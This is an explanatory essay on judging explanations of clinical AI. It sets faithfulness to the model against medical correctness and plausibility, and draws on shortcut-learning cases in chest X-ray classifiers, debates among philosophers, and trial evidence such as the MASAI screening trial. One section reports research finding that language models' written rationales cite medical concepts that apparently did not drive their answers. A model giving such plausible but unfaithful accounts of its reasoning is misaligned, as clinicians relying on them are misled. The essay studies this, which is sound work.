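# Judging explanations of clinical AI: scientific correctness, faithfulness to the model, and what clinicians can check

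## What an explanation of a medical AI output can be right or wrong about

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a percentage risk of sepsis, or the label "pneumonia: 82%" beside a chest X-ray. Some of these systems, such as a ten-item points score, are simple enough for a doctor to follow line by line and need no further explanation. Neural networks, the usual choice for medical images, compute an output from an input using millions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow that calculation in the same way. Developers therefore often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

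Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, reviewed the reasons for wanting explanations. Clinicians want to check that a model used appropriate features, they have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, and researchers hope to learn something new from the patterns a model has learned. In the United States there is also a legal reason. A 2016 act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software should enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2026).

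### What the clinician sees

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a coloured overlay that marks which parts of an image most influenced the output. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, showed such maps to six neurosurgeons. Each surgeon saw a brain tumour on four kinds of MRI scan, with redder areas counting for more in the model's grading of the tumour. The surgeons rated how closely the red areas matched their own clinical judgement. One gave a map 75 out of 100 because it marked the tumour well on one scan, but the surgeon wanted more weight on the contrast-enhanced scan, where they spend most of their reading time.

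When a patient's record is made of numbers, the explanation is commonly a list of Shapley values. Each value is one input feature's share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction, calculated with a formula from game theory. If the average risk of heart disease is 12% and this patient's is 30%, the list might show blood pressure +9 points, cholesterol +6, age +5 and non-smoker −2, which add up to the 18-point difference. These shares describe the model's arithmetic. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a contribution to an output does not by itself identify a cause of disease or a treatment that would work.

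A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the kidney alert would not have fired if the creatinine had been 1.1 instead of 1.9. A looser version for images shows the change as a picture. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) used a generative network to redraw COVID-negative chest X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. The redrawn lungs were whiter on both sides, as a radiologist would expect, but the network also frequently added or removed the letters that mark the patient's left or right.

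A language model's written rationale is the kind of explanation that looks most like what a colleague would offer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, an exam case about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel overriding the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The model chose "low parathyroid hormone", the finding that goes with DiGeorge syndrome, a deletion on chromosome 22. It cited five concepts in support: the malformed features, the heart anomaly, the mother's substance use, the syndrome itself and underactive parathyroid glands. The rationale sounds medically plausible, but that doesn't show whether those concepts influenced the model's choice.

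### The pneumonia classifier

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known case of an image model that used more than signs of disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana University's network as an outside test. Of the 158,323 X-rays in total, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

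Zech and colleagues scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai films reached 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana films. Ranking patients in the same two-hospital test only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave 0.861.

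The group trained another network solely to identify the hospital from the pixels, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The token wasn't necessary, though, since most regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify its origin with at least 95% certainty.

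The group then tested whether pneumonia networks use such differences. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on films from the training hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on films from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

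Later retellings go further. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), for example, describes pneumonia networks as relying on metal tokens instead of learning the signs of the disease. But the heatmap of the token came from the network that identified hospitals, not one that predicted pneumonia. The pneumonia network trained on pooled data also still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where recognizing the hospital could not help it tell which patients were sick. Some of that ability presumably came from signs in the lungs, but some may have come from other cues within a hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time. The size of the performance drop in Indiana is also uncertain, because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

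Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* shows heatmaps of a network that predicted pneumonia. The network ranked one film at the 97.5th percentile for pneumonia risk, and the patient did have signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. But the heatmap showed negative weight on two of the most suspicious patches there, and the strongest positive weight lay along the bottom edge of the image. On another film, positive weight fell on the side markers and on the word PORTABLE, which labels films taken with machines that technicians bring to patients too ill to leave their beds.

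### Four questions about one map

Suppose the pooled network flags a patient at Mount Sinai, and the map beside the result highlights the metal token but not the lungs. One can ask four questions about that map, and they have different answers.

An explanation is faithful, or in some authors' terms has fidelity or truthfulness, if it describes what the model used. A map that highlights the token is faithful if the token raised the score. Jin and colleagues say that neither people's judgement nor their annotations can measure faithfulness, because people don't know what goes on inside the model. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as covering the token and seeing whether the score falls.

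An explanation is scientifically correct to the degree that it states a relation that holds between the patient's features and the disease or outcome. An explanation that cites the token is incorrect by this standard, because the token is not part of the patient and has no bearing on an infection. It is a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in the training data without any medical connection to the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that identifying a signal as a shortcut takes subject expertise. That judgment is easy for the token but harder for the PORTABLE label, because sicker patients do get portable X-rays, at Mount Sinai and everywhere else. Whether such a dependable association is enough for correctness is disputed.

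An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what the clinician already believes. A radiologist who expects pneumonia in the lungs will find the map absurd. Plausibility and scientific correctness usually coincide, as they do for this film, which may be why authors tend to merge them. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by four scientists at the FDA, defines plausibility as alignment with a "ground truth" that human experts supply, and includes agreement with established medical knowledge in it. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose distinction between plausibility and faithfulness much of this literature follows, used the term for how far an explanation convinces its reader, according to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). The difference between plausibility and scientific correctness matters whenever experts are wrong.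 Before the 1980s, most physicians attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid. They would have found an explanation that pointed to a bacterium implausible, even though it would have been right for most ulcers.

Whether an explanation is useful depends on the task. A map that highlights a token on an X-ray does not help a radiologist find an infiltrate, but it may be the most valuable image available to a hospital deciding whether to install the system. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes a skin-lesion model that relied on the dark corners of the photographs, and suggests that a map highlighting a clearly irrelevant region could be a signal to ignore the prediction. However, a map that highlights the lesion does not show that the model has learned anything clinically meaningful. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish usefulness,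 for example by having them do the same task with and without the explanation.

Another method might produce a map for the same patient and the same score that highlights the lower right lung, where there is an infiltrate. The radiologist would find this map plausible, and it marks real disease. But if the score came from the token, the map is unfaithful to the model.

This can happen because post-hoc maps are approximations, and some are poor. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted a hospital tag in X-rays so that a classifier for enlarged hearts would learn to use it, then measured how much of the tag fell within the most strongly highlighted tenth of the image. With one widely used method, Guided Backpropagation, planted signals scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on them. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, picked out the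 tag very well. What the radiologist sees can therefore depend on which method the developer installed. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* gives a milder example from real images. Coarse maps of a COVID-19 model centred on the lower lungs and the heart's margins, while finer maps of the same model also picked out monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

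### When the model and the disease come apart

Crossing faithfulness with scientific correctness gives four combinations, and clinical studies supply an instance of each.

| Explanation | Clinical instance | What a clinician could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, medically right | The newborn's rationale cites her heart anomaly, and deleting it from the case changes the answer (Bolla and colleagues) | That a good reason guarantees a correct answer |
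| Faithful, medically wrong | A map of a COVID-19 classifier highlights the side marker, and swapping the marker shifts the prediction (DeGrave and colleagues) | That the map is broken, that the patient is well, or that the highlighted region shows the disease |
| Unfaithful, medically right | The same rationale cites the newborn's malformed features, and deleting them leaves the answer unchanged (Bolla and colleagues) | That the model relies on those signs and will do so for the next patient |
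| Unfaithful, medically wrong | A map of a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays flags a hospital tag that the model ignores (Adebayo and colleagues) | That a sound model depends on a shortcut |

The COVID-19 case is the more firmly established of the two mixed cases because DeGrave and colleagues tested the model as well as mapping it. When they swapped side markers between positive and negative films, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A radiologist who sees the marker highlighted may assume that the map is wrong, because no sensible system would rely on a marker, and keep trusting the diagnosis. Or the radiologist may conclude that the patient is healthy, but that doesn't follow either. The patient in Zech's post whose score came from the edge of the frame had signs of pneumonia. A score produced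 for a bad reason is poor evidence either that the patient has the disease or that the patient does not.

Some wrong regions look plausible. The COVID-19 maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess the disease. DeGrave and colleagues attributed this to differences in how the two groups of patients were positioned. A clinician who used the map to learn about the disease could conclude that COVID-19 produces visible signs at the diaphragm.

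The explanation for the newborn is medically correct but may misstate what the model relied on. A cleft palate and a small jaw do belong to DiGeorge syndrome, so a paediatrician reading the rationale would find nothing wrong with it, and might expect the model to recognise another baby with the same face and a normal heart. That expectation is doubtful, because the model gave the same answer when the facial signs were deleted and changed it when the heart anomaly was deleted. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the facial signs, since a sign can matter in combination with others even if deleting it alone changes nothing. Bolla and colleagues also describe their measure as a test of how the output responds, not of the internal mechanism. Still, across 150 exam questions and six models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

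The newborn's rationale fits two rows of the table, as explanations typically do. An explanation usually makes several claims, some of which may be faithful to the model and others not, so a single grade for the whole can hide the part that matters. A high mark for medical content also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls for scoring medical content and faithfulness separately, because a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

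Lago and colleagues find no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good, and the choice of criteria can determine which explanations clinicians see. They would test an explanation method for plausibility, then for fidelity, and give clinicians only the methods that pass both tests. If a classifier relied on the metal token, a method that faithfully showed this would fail the plausibility test, and clinicians would never see the map that could have warned them.

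People also differ in which of the four properties they can judge. A radiologist can tell in seconds whether a map matches expectation. Checking whether it matches the model takes experiments on the model, and checking whether it matches the disease may take a test that nobody has ordered. Even Zech and colleagues, who built their networks themselves, noticed the different scanners at Mount Sinai only after going through the images by hand. Which of the four properties should decide whether an explanation is good, and who can tell?

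## The case for holding explanations to the standard of science

One view is that explanations of clinical AI should be judged by their scientific correctness, because medicine already has a standard for explanations and AI in medicine should meet it. The philosopher Juan Durán defends a version that focuses on the parts an explanation must have to count as scientific. The philosopher of science Florian Boge and the bioinformatician Axel Mosig ask for explanations that an experiment could prove wrong.

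### The parts of a scientific explanation

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, divides an explanation into three parts: what is to be explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans), and the relation between them. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, illustrate the parts with an oar that looks bent to someone in a rowboat. The oar's bent look is the explanandum. The explanans is the law of refraction, together with the facts that the oar is straight and partly in the water. The relation is deduction, because the law and the facts imply that the oar will look bent. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed this deductive model in 1948. Later philosophers replaced deduction with statistical relevance, causes or mechanisms, and Durán stays neutral between these theories.

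Hempel also required that both the explaining statements and the statement they explain be true. An account that has the right form but is false is only a potential explanation. If a system attributes its pneumonia score to an infiltrate in the lower right lung, but the lung is clear, the doctor has received only a potential explanation.

Durán mainly objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. Knoks and Raleigh reconstruct this argument in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*. Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model. LIME, for instance, fits a linear formula that imitates the neural network for inputs close to the patient's. The formula takes in features and returns a prediction with a weight on each feature. This is another prediction, so a doctor can still ask why an irregular border should count towards melanoma, or why the network counted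 it. What the formula shows about the network also depends on some formal connection between the two, such as a shared structure, which Durán objects that nobody specifies. Knoks and Raleigh add that loose similarity isn't enough, because any two systems are similar in some respect.

Durán compares these methods to Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy accounted for the planets' occasional backward drift across the sky by having them move on circles around other circles, with the Earth near the centre. His model describes the drift, but we can't learn from it why the planets appear to move backwards, because they don't move on such circles.

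This standard may be too strict. Andrés Páez accepts that simplified models of a neural network are, strictly speaking, false, but so is Newtonian physics, and engineers still use it to understand why a bridge collapsed. Will Fleisher likewise compares LIME to the idealized models that scientists use everywhere. Knoks and Raleigh agree that a simplified model can in principle give some real understanding. But they argue that engineers know what their calculations leave out, while someone who simplifies a neural network does not know how it turns inputs into outputs, and so cannot tell when the omitted parts will matter.

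Some methods do supply a formal link. Mattioli and colleagues describe abductive explanations, which give a minimal set of input features sufficient for the model's answer. For example, an age over 75 and a creatinine above 2 might guarantee the label "high risk", whatever else is in the record. Logic guarantees only the link to the model, so the proof would be equally valid if the model had learned something false about kidneys. Durán's formal connection therefore secures faithfulness to the model, but truth about the disease needs a separate argument.

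### The argument from medicine's own standards

*Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) argues that explanations of AI should be held to the standard of science. It criticizes the common practice of showing heatmaps to experts and asking whether they look right.

Their first premise is that modern medicine rests on science. They ask why anyone should "impose much weaker standards on the science of AI", especially when the stakes are high. This puts the burden of proof on those who want an exemption. It leaves open how high the standard should be, because medicine does not require an explanation for everything it uses. A drug needs evidence that it works, but a known mechanism is welcome and not always available.

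The second premise is that in science, expert approval does not settle whether an explanation is good. Experts can read the same heatmap in different ways, for example. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) cites a more general reason for doubt, a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation. Langer studied people about to use a photocopier, so her finding doesn't settle how doctors judge heatmaps, but there is direct evidence on that question. Experts are still needed to design the experiment and read the result, and Boge and Mosig deny only that expert approval is the final test.

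The third premise is that an explanation earns scientific credibility by having consequences that observation could contradict. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) takes its warning example from evolutionary biology. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues could invent a useful purpose for any trait of any animal, and that no observation could refute this practice. Biologists can still test individual explanations by natural selection, and have tested some, so Boge and Mosig don't conclude that such explanations are unscientific. They want explanations of AI tested the same way. Even the most plausible story about a heatmap is a hypothesis, and someone should derive a prediction from it and check whether the prediction holds.

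If all three premises hold, explanations of medical AI need testable consequences. Schuhmacher and colleagues had already formalized this requirement in 2022. In their framework, an explanation predicts the results of further experiments on the patient's tissue.

### Lemons and lithium

Boge and Mosig's main evidence that explanation matters in practice is the history of scurvy. In what many consider the first randomized controlled trial, published in 1753, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease. The British navy began to issue lemons to all sailors in the 1790s, but then the remedy started to fail. Lemon juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper, and the West Indian limes that replaced Mediterranean lemons worked less well. No one could explain why guinea pigs got scurvy and rats did not. These problems kept the remedy in dispute for more than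 a century, until Albert Szent-Györgyi and Norman Haworth identified vitamin C as the active substance in the early 1930s. The discovery explained the failures and led to cheap synthetic vitamin C.

The failures also show what Boge and Mosig mean by a test. They don't require that a single observation refute a hypothesis once and for all, as Karl Popper did, because thresholds for refutation are arbitrary. Instead they adopt a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis H and a new piece of evidence E, with all earlier evidence taken as given, it is

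power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. For example, suppose E is the failure of boiled juice to cure scurvy, and a naval doctor is considering the hypothesis that lemons contain a special substance that heat destroys. Using invented numbers, if boiled juice fails, the doctor thinks this hypothesis is 80% likely, and if it works, 20% likely. Its explanatory power is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. The rival hypothesis, that any citrus juice cures scurvy, is 5% likely if boiled juice fails and 60% likely if it works, which gives about −0.85. Both hypotheses fitted Lind's trial equally well, but the boiled juice separates them. The best tests push the two scores towards 1 and −1.

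A sceptic could reply that the sailors needed better trials, not a theory. Lind treated a dozen men, only two of them with citrus fruit, and what later failed was a different product from the fresh fruit he gave them. A trial of boiled lime juice would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of vitamins. Boge and Mosig answer both this objection and the view that reliability is enough by arguing that scientists convince themselves a result is real by varying the conditions. Robert Brown, for example, watched pollen grains jitter in water, then tried lifeless materials, other containers and other lighting. With an unexplained neural network, researchers typically can't tell which variations matter. Before vitamin C was discovered, nobody had a reason to try copper-free storage. Similarly, someone who takes the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues for detectors of lung disease has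 no reason to vary the share of patients from each hospital. Explanations help researchers work out where to look for failures. That is a good reason to want them, but it doesn't show that a system that has passed many varied tests is untrustworthy without one.

By contrast, nobody knows how lithium works, though randomized trials support it as a treatment for bipolar disorder. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but for each it is unclear whether it produces the benefit or only the side effects. Boge and Mosig take this as an example of what medicine loses without an explanation, since vitamin C could be improved in ways that lithium so far cannot. But doctors still prescribe lithium, and most would think it wrong to withhold it until the mechanism is known. The two cases together suggest that explanations improve treatments, but that a treatment can be acceptable without one.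 An AI alert based on electrocardiograms may be a case similar to lithium. Boge and Mosig cite a trial with more than 15,000 patients in which the alert was associated with significantly fewer deaths within 90 days.

A drug's mechanism closely resembles a model's in one respect. Switching from lemons to limes to prevent scurvy was like moving a classifier to a hospital with different scanners. In both cases, people could have predicted the trouble if they had known why the lemons or the classifier worked.

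The analogy between drugs and diagnostic models is looser in other respects. A drug acts in the patient's body, so explaining how it works also explains something about the disease. The discovery of vitamin C explained both why citrus fruit cured scurvy and what caused the disease. A diagnostic model's score depends on two separate processes. The infection produces a shadow on the X-ray, and the model turns the X-ray into a score. Explaining one process leaves the other unexplained. Vitamin C also explains scurvy in general, while a heatmap applies only to one patient on one day. Researchers can also experiment on a model far more freely than on a body. They can swap the side markers on its X-rays or retrain it without one hospital's data, at no risk to anybody. Ignorance of how a classifier works is therefore harder to excuse than ignorance of how lithium works.

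### Explaining the model or the disease

The two processes correspond to two things that people want explained: the model's prediction and the real quantity it predicts, such as the patient's actual disease. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much confusion in the field to ambiguity about which of the two is being explained.

Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow view of explainable AI from a broad one, with the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Zachary Lipton as opposing examples. Rudin takes the narrow view that an explanation in this field is about how a model works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". Lipton takes the broad view that an interpretation can be informative without explaining the model's inner workings, because "the real goal might be to explore the underlying structure of the data". On the broad view, an explanation may concern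 the real-world reasons for the model's success, meaning the processes that produced the patterns in the data that the model exploits.

The same method can serve both purposes. If researchers run LIME on cases they already understand, they learn about the model. If they assume the model is reliable and run LIME on cases of a disease they don't understand, the highlighted features may point to an unknown mechanism. Other methods serve only one purpose. For example, particle physicists have removed a known physical quantity from a network's data and found that its performance collapsed. This showed what information the network had been using, but not how it stored or processed that information.

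Boge and Mosig's best example of the broad kind comes from pharmacology. Some drug compounds act on two proteins instead of one, and chemists would like to know why. Christian Feldmann and colleagues trained models to recognize these dual-target compounds, then used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that mattered most to the predictions. In several cases, the highlighted atoms formed the structure of caffeine. The few single-target compounds that contained caffeine were nearly all misclassified as dual-target, which suggests that the models relied on it. This led to the chemical hypothesis that the caffeine structure causes the dual action in a certain class of compounds. A literature search then turned up an earlier study of different caffeine derivatives that acted on the same kind of protein pair.

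Boge and Mosig call this the only reasonable explanation left, which is too strong. The misclassified compounds contain caffeine but act on a single protein, so caffeine alone does not produce the dual action. Boge and Mosig also describe an experiment that would settle more, in which chemists alter the caffeine part of a compound and see whether the dual action disappears. Still, the case has the form they ask for, because an explanation of a model suggested a claim about the world that evidence from outside the model's data could have contradicted.

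Their medical examples achieve less, by their own account. When a heatmap marks the part of a tissue sample that led a network to report cancer, and a laboratory confirms tumour there, they class the result only as understanding of the model, because pathologists already know what a tumour is. In another example, heatmaps from a colon cancer classifier marked mucus-rich areas, which researchers had already linked to the subtype in question. The explanation used that known link to interpret the maps, so the agreement could not also count as a test of the explanation. The same applies to any heatmap that a doctor accepts because it matches established knowledge.

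### Can an opaque model improve understanding?

The broad view assumes that people can learn about a disease from a model they cannot follow. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that they can, and that the limit on their understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. However it is programmed, this model helps people understand real cities to the extent that evidence shows real households behave that way. Knoks and Raleigh report that, by the same reasoning, she thinks a network that detects melanoma can improve our understanding of how to classify moles, but a network that infers sexual orientation from faces cannot help us understand how orientation and appearance are related.

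Medical models support her view that transparency is not the issue. Suppose a hospital used a points score for pneumonia that added ten points for any X-ray taken at Mount Sinai. Everyone could follow the calculation, but they would learn nothing about pneumonia from it.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that her claim holds only for a weak kind of understanding. A model that nobody understands can help people understand a subject better overall, in that they know more facts about it and how those facts fit together. Understanding why something happens is a stronger kind and requires an explanation, and they argue that the model's opacity hinders it.

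Boge and Mosig weigh the two positions using the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind laboratory. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem scientists had been unable to solve for half a century. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 known structures, so the evidence linking it to real proteins is about as strong as anyone could want. AlphaFold2 still doesn't explain folding, so link uncertainty can't be the only obstacle. Its predictions have given biologists the shapes of many more proteins, but not the mechanism by which a chain of amino acids folds. The science writer Philip Ball remarked that the program bypasses the protein-folding problem more than it solves it.

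A strong link is therefore not sufficient for understanding why, which favours Räz and Beisbart. But they want to know how the network works in general, whereas Boge and Mosig think it is enough to know what the network has learned, as the particle physicists did. There are early signs that this could work for AlphaFold2. Other researchers have found evidence that it learned part of the physics of folding. One group treated AlphaFold2's confidence in each part of a protein as a measure of how flexible that part is, and compared the result with physical simulations. The comparison yielded information about how proteins move, though the simulations supplied the explanatory part.

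Little disagreement with Sullivan remains. She too sees a role for saliency maps, and Knoks and Raleigh point out that evidence can't reduce link uncertainty until somebody has identified what the parts of a network represent. The parts of Schelling's model are labelled from the start, but with a chest X-ray network, researchers have to find out that it responds to side markers before they can ask whether side markers have anything to do with pneumonia. So even researchers who want to learn about the disease from a model first need a faithful explanation of what the model used.

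### Which explanations the argument covers

Boge and Mosig (2024) draw the general conclusion that explanations in biomedical AI should be scientific explanations. Their premises support a narrower claim, which does not require every explanation a clinician sees to be correct about the disease.

An explanation can be testable and still be false. The citrus hypothesis, for example, was testable and failed when tested. Being testable makes an explanation a candidate for acceptance, but only test results can make it credible.

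Claims about a model are also testable. DeGrave and colleagues traced a COVID-19 classifier's predictions to side markers. Their explanation of its behaviour was scientific and backed by an experiment, but it contained no truth about COVID-19. A rule that admitted only medically correct explanations would exclude it. The premises give no reason to do so, since medicine's scientific standards demand that a claim about a classifier be true of the classifier. In their 2025 paper, Boge and Mosig themselves put most weight on explanations whose target is "the reality behind the data".

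So the argument requires explanations to be medically correct only when someone offers them as claims about disease. This still covers many explanations, because heatmaps seldom come with a statement of what they are meant to explain. A radiologist who sees red over an infiltrate will probably take it as a sign of pneumonia there, even if the developer meant only that those pixels raised the model's score. A developer who wants the map judged only as a description of the model would have to label it that way, and the hospital would have to keep doctors from citing it as a reason for treatment.

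Some philosophers give the purpose of an explanation a larger role. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes up the view that an explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, so that different goals can justify different types of explanation. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, apply this to medicine. They argue that a list of feature contributions may be enough to communicate a risk, while a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or a mechanism. Durán accepts that what a doctor or a patient should hear depends on the audience, but holds that what makes something an explanation does not. The two positions can be combined. The context can determine whether the doctor is asking about the model or the patient, but it cannot make a false answer about the patient a good one.

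Boge and Mosig's standard can be used to decide which explanations clinicians may see, but an explanation that fails its test can also give a hospital reason to examine the system more closely. If a heatmap is supposed to mark tumour and the laboratory finds none there, the result casts doubt on the network as well as on the map.

They do not say what makes one testable explanation stronger or more useful than another for a given medical purpose, only that some hypotheses suggest more experiments than others. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, proposes that an explanation is a generalization about what would happen if things were different, and that it is better if it uses more abstract variables, covers more cases or is more accurate. "Vitamin C deficiency causes scurvy" is better than "lemons cure scurvy" by all three criteria. But these criteria can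 conflict in clinical practice, where a broad generalization about pneumonia may be less useful than a narrow one about patients on ventilators.

Boge and Mosig also exclude objects that change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction. This matters for some clinical software, since a patient who hears that a system expects them to miss an appointment may make sure to attend. Boge and Mosig do not promise that explanations will improve accuracy. As of 2024, when they wrote, researchers had not systematically run the tests that their examples allowed.

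The largest open question is how much explanation a particular system needs. They expect to answer it case by case, as with drugs, and concede that some systems supported by good trials may run stably for a long time without being explained. They write that the need for explanation will become obvious where unexplained failures occur. In a diagnostic system, those failures are wrong diagnoses, so some patients will already have been misdiagnosed before anyone asks for an explanation.

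## The case for judging by accuracy, reliability or purpose instead

Boge and Mosig concede that a well-tested system may run for years without an explanation. Other authors reject correctness about the disease as the standard. Some would judge a system by its accuracy, and others by whether a reliable process produced its output. A third group still wants explanations but judges them by how well they serve the person who asked.

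### Acting without knowing why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for accuracy in 2019. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) report his view that medicine's knowledge of causes is at an early stage, and that doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism.

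Suppose an opaque system finds 92 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 88. A hospital that picks the readable system needs a reason it could give to the four additional patients whose cancers would be missed. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits offset the harm.

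London also holds that trials are often a better guide than theory, and many examples from medical history support this view. Doctors used to give patients dopamine to protect their kidneys because it increases urine flow, but trials did not show that it protected them. Pierce and colleagues write that randomized trials linked dopamine to more kidney injury and more deaths. A well-known trial of low-dose dopamine in 328 intensive care patients, published in 2000, found neither benefit nor harm.

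Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many cardiologists in the 1980s expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

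For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They wrongly believed that the disease spread outwards in an orderly way, so wider surgery would catch more of it. An American trial that began in 1971 compared this operation, called radical mastectomy, with less extensive ones and found no significant difference in survival after 25 years.

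These cases show the danger of trusting a mechanism that nobody has tested against outcomes. They are a weaker objection to Boge and Mosig, who also ask for tests. In the first two cases the mechanism was real, since dopamine does increase urine output and the heart drugs do suppress extra beats. The mistake was to assume that patients would therefore live longer. Similarly, a heatmap that correctly marks an infiltrate doesn't show that acting on the alert will help the patient.

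The charge of lethal prejudice also assumes that the readable system is less accurate, which is not always true. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite a stroke prediction model that is as easy to read as a conventional score and matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data are a few meaningful entries in a patient's record. But they expect readable models to be significantly less accurate with images and genetic sequences, which have an enormous number of inputs.

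### What trials of clinical AI have found

Hatherley and colleagues object that the case for accuracy assumes that accuracy on stored test cases leads to benefits for patients. An alert helps only if a clinician interprets it properly and acts on it, and the patient accepts the treatment. Hatherley and colleagues therefore conclude that patients could sometimes do better with a less accurate system that clinicians understand than with a more accurate one that clinicians ignore or misread. London, who has asked for trials that compare a system with standard care on clinically meaningful outcomes, can accept this. The case for accuracy then depends on whether anyone runs such trials.

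By 2024, the evidence from trials was encouraging but limited. Ryan Han and colleagues reviewed 86 randomized trials of AI in clinical practice that year and found that 81% had a positive result on their main measure. However, that measure was usually diagnostic yield or performance, not whether patients lived longer or felt better. Most trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients.

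The Swedish MASAI trial of mammography screening enrolled more than 105,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The results published in 2026 concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which the earlier round may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not worse. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

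This comes close to the evidence London asks for, and nobody had to explain why the network gave one mammogram a higher score than another. But interval cancers are a stand-in for deaths, and the trial tested only one AI system with one make of mammography machine. The trial also doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary, because the software marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and the trial did not compare scores with marks to scores alone.

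### Trust in a reliable process

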